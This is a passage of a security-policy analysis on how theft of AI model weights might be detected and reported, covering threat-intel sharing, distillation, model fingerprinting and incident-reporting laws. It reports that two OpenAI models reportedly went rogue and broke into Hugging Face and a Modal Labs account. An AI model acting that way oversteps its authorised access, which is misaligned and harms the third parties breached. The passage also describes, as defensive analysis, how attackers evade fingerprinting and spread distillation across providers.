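Other plans more closely resemble the exchange that DC3 runs for contractors. In July, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center. In US security policy, a fusion center is usually an office where several agencies pool what they know. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Both were proposals at the time. An AI company that wants warnings about intruders still depends mostly on the FBI, the NSA and its own contacts.

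A tip from an allied service would probably go to the NSA or the FBI first, as the tip about RUAG went to the Swiss intelligence service. Allies also have AI companies and data centers to protect, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and American companies keep models in data centers abroad. An ally that has never tested a model would find it harder to recognize a copy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the US government had not published its framework for AI models by October, which left unclear whether companies may share models with other governments.

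### Shared hosts and suppliers

A cloud provider may be the outsider best placed to notice a theft. It can see logins to a customer's account and how much data leaves the rented machines. If it finds an intruder at one customer, it can search for the same traces at others. But it usually can't read the customer's encrypted data, and it may not know which large transfers the customer has approved.

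Other victims' investigations are less likely to expose a thief who targets only AI companies, because there are fewer victims. In the earlier example, an intruder used one server against 71 victims, each victim had a 3% chance of noticing, and one discovery exposed every intrusion, so the chance of exposure was 88%. With five victims, it would be 14% (1 − 0.97^5). A state that wants weights from five companies can also easily afford separate servers and tools for each.

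A theft is more likely to be noticed if the intruder gets in through a product that thousands of ordinary businesses also use. FireEye was using SolarWinds software when it found the back door, and its discovery helped the product's other users. An AI company that builds most of its own software gives up some of this protection, though it also avoids the flaws in other companies' software.

An unusual case from July 2026 shows how a list of victims can grow. OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models (The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026)). *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) then reported that the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had confirmed that an account there had also been targeted. By late September OpenAI said it had notified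 dozens of affected parties about this and other incidents. Presumably its own records of what the models had done helped it identify those parties. When the intruder is a foreign state, investigators get comparable records only if they can gain access to that state's servers.

### What the companies can see themselves

AI companies publish more about their security controls, such as Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, than about the intruders those controls have caught.

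Public evidence is better for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had done this to their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Chinese companies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could easily be one busy customer's normal use, so Anthropic had to connect many accounts to see the campaign.

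The government followed in April, when the White House planned to share information about distillation with AI companies. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a warning that named six Chinese companies. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and had spread the work over several providers so that none would see all of it. The agencies advised AI companies to share intelligence with each other.

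The companies spoke publicly about distillation seven months before the agencies' warning. This suggests the companies are good at finding misuse of their services, though the agencies may have known for longer. The timing is weaker evidence that the companies could find a thief in their networks. Every distillation request goes through a company's own service, which records it, but someone who copies weights from a storage server never uses that service.

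### A rival's model that resembles the stolen one

Unlike a contractor's drawing, a stolen model may be recognized after the theft by the answers it gives. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model's files publicly on Hugging Face, where anyone could test them. People who tried the model noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

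Researchers have turned such comparisons into tests called fingerprinting. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese reported in 2024 that their method, LLMmap, could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. This helps identify which known model an application runs on. Proving theft is a different task, because a thief can train the model further, and a distilled model may resemble the original even though nobody stole any weights.

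Suppose there are 100 rival models. One contains stolen weights, 20 were made by distillation and 79 are unrelated. A test for resemblance flags 95% of stolen models, half of the distilled ones and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 12 models, and each flagged model would have only an 8% chance of containing stolen weights. Resemblance alone is therefore enough to justify an investigation, but not an accusation.

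Secret markers can work better. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it to give odd answers to a few odd questions that nobody else knows. Suppose there are ten questions and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the expected answer to each. Its chance of giving at least three expected answers is about one in eight million. A distilled model usually won't give the expected answers either, because its makers never asked the secret questions.

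The developer has to add the markers before the theft, though, and a thief can try to remove them or filter the model's answers. Nasery and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers could defeat ten published fingerprinting schemes by adapting to them, while keeping the model useful. Comparing the weights directly is harder to fool, but investigators would seldom get a copy from a foreign government.

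All these tests also require the thief to let outsiders use the model, so they could expose a company that sells access to it but not an intelligence service that uses it only in its own offices.

### What the new AI laws require companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Weight theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company that discovers a foreign state has copied its best model, but knows of no injuries, doesn't have to report the theft under this provision.

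Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Outsiders can compare these plans but not how well they work, because incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the emergency office publishes only anonymous summaries, beginning in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's first version, from June 2025, counted theft of weights as an incident if it provided evidence of increased risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so a theft without known injuries probably falls outside it as well.

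The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, generally within five days. This may be a US signatory's clearest commitment to tell any government about such a theft.

Like other defense contractors, AI companies with Pentagon contracts must also report breaches within 72 hours, but only if the breach affects defense information or support that a contract identifies as critical. A commercial model may involve neither. As with contractors, all these deadlines start only after someone notices the theft.

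### What silence proves

Even without a report, silence is some evidence, because a theft might have come to light. How much it is worth depends on two numbers. Call *p* the probability of a theft before considering the silence, and *d* the probability that the public would have heard of a theft by now. The probability of a theft, given silence, is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Among 1,000 imaginary companies with *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5, thieves steal weights from 300, and the public hears about 150 of those thefts. Of the 850 companies with no publicly known theft, 150, or 18%, have lost their weights. If the public hears of only one theft in ten, 270 of the 970 companies with no publicly known theft are victims, or 28%, which is barely below the original estimate of 30%.

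| Probability of theft before silence | After silence, *d* = 0.1 | After silence, *d* = 0.5 | After silence, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

The value of *d* depends on whether somebody notices the theft and whether somebody makes it public. If defenders notice half of all thefts but only one in five of those becomes public, *d* is 0.1. The OpenAI break-in stayed private for more than a year after the company knew about it, and the three Japanese suppliers were also slow to disclose theirs. An outsider should therefore choose a lower *d* than a company's own security chief, who would hear of a discovery at once.

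Recent thefts have also had less time to surface. If defenders have the same chance of noticing a theft each day and the median time to discovery is 122 days, they notice only 16% of thefts within the first 30 days. Even if every discovery became public immediately, a month of silence would lower a 30% estimate of the probability of theft only to 27%. Within two years, defenders would discover 98% of thefts, so silence would be very reassuring. But published medians leave out intruders who are never found. If half of all thieves are never found, *d* cannot exceed 0.5, however long the silence lasts.

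A government may care more about whether anyone has stolen from any of the leading companies. With five companies, a 30% chance of theft at each and independent outcomes, the chance of at least one theft is 83% before considering the silence. Accounting for the silence lowers it to 62% if *d* is 0.5 and to 80% if *d* is 0.1. These percentages only illustrate the method, because nobody has a well-founded value for *p*. A reader who thinks 1% is more realistic will still find a theft unlikely after any amount of silence.

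### How well the contractor record transfers

There are good reasons to expect AI companies to notice intruders sooner than defense contractors did. They are few in number, can pay for excellent security teams, and keep weights in far fewer places than contractors keep drawings. Google owns Mandiant, a security firm that tracks state hackers. Many of the worst contractor cases date from before 2017, when monitoring was poorer. High-tech companies were also among the largest groups of Mandiant's clients in 2025, so Mandiant's recent figures may be a better guide than those from 2011.

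Governments also watch the leading AI companies more closely than they watched a typical defense supplier. If the NSA already talks to a company every month, it can pass on a warning without first convincing someone there that the call is genuine.

But close attention didn't keep intruders out of RUAG, which the Swiss government owned, or QinetiQ, which received repeated warnings. The government also looks mostly at what AI companies' models can do, and much less at who is in their networks.

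A young AI company has fewer forgotten machines and fewer old networks from mergers, but it may add data centers, cloud partners and employees so quickly that nobody knows what normal traffic looks like. Defense contractors have also had years of sharing information with DC3 and a fixed deadline for reporting intrusions. Comparable arrangements for AI companies are recent, voluntary or still being planned.

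A stolen password or a back door in a VPN gateway works much the same way at an AI company as at a defense contractor, so the contractor cases should be a reasonable guide to how long an intruder might stay unnoticed before touching the weights. They are a poorer guide to the copying, because the size of the files and a limit on outgoing data can help the defender. They are little help with insiders, for whom Ding's 587 days are more relevant than Mandiant's 122.
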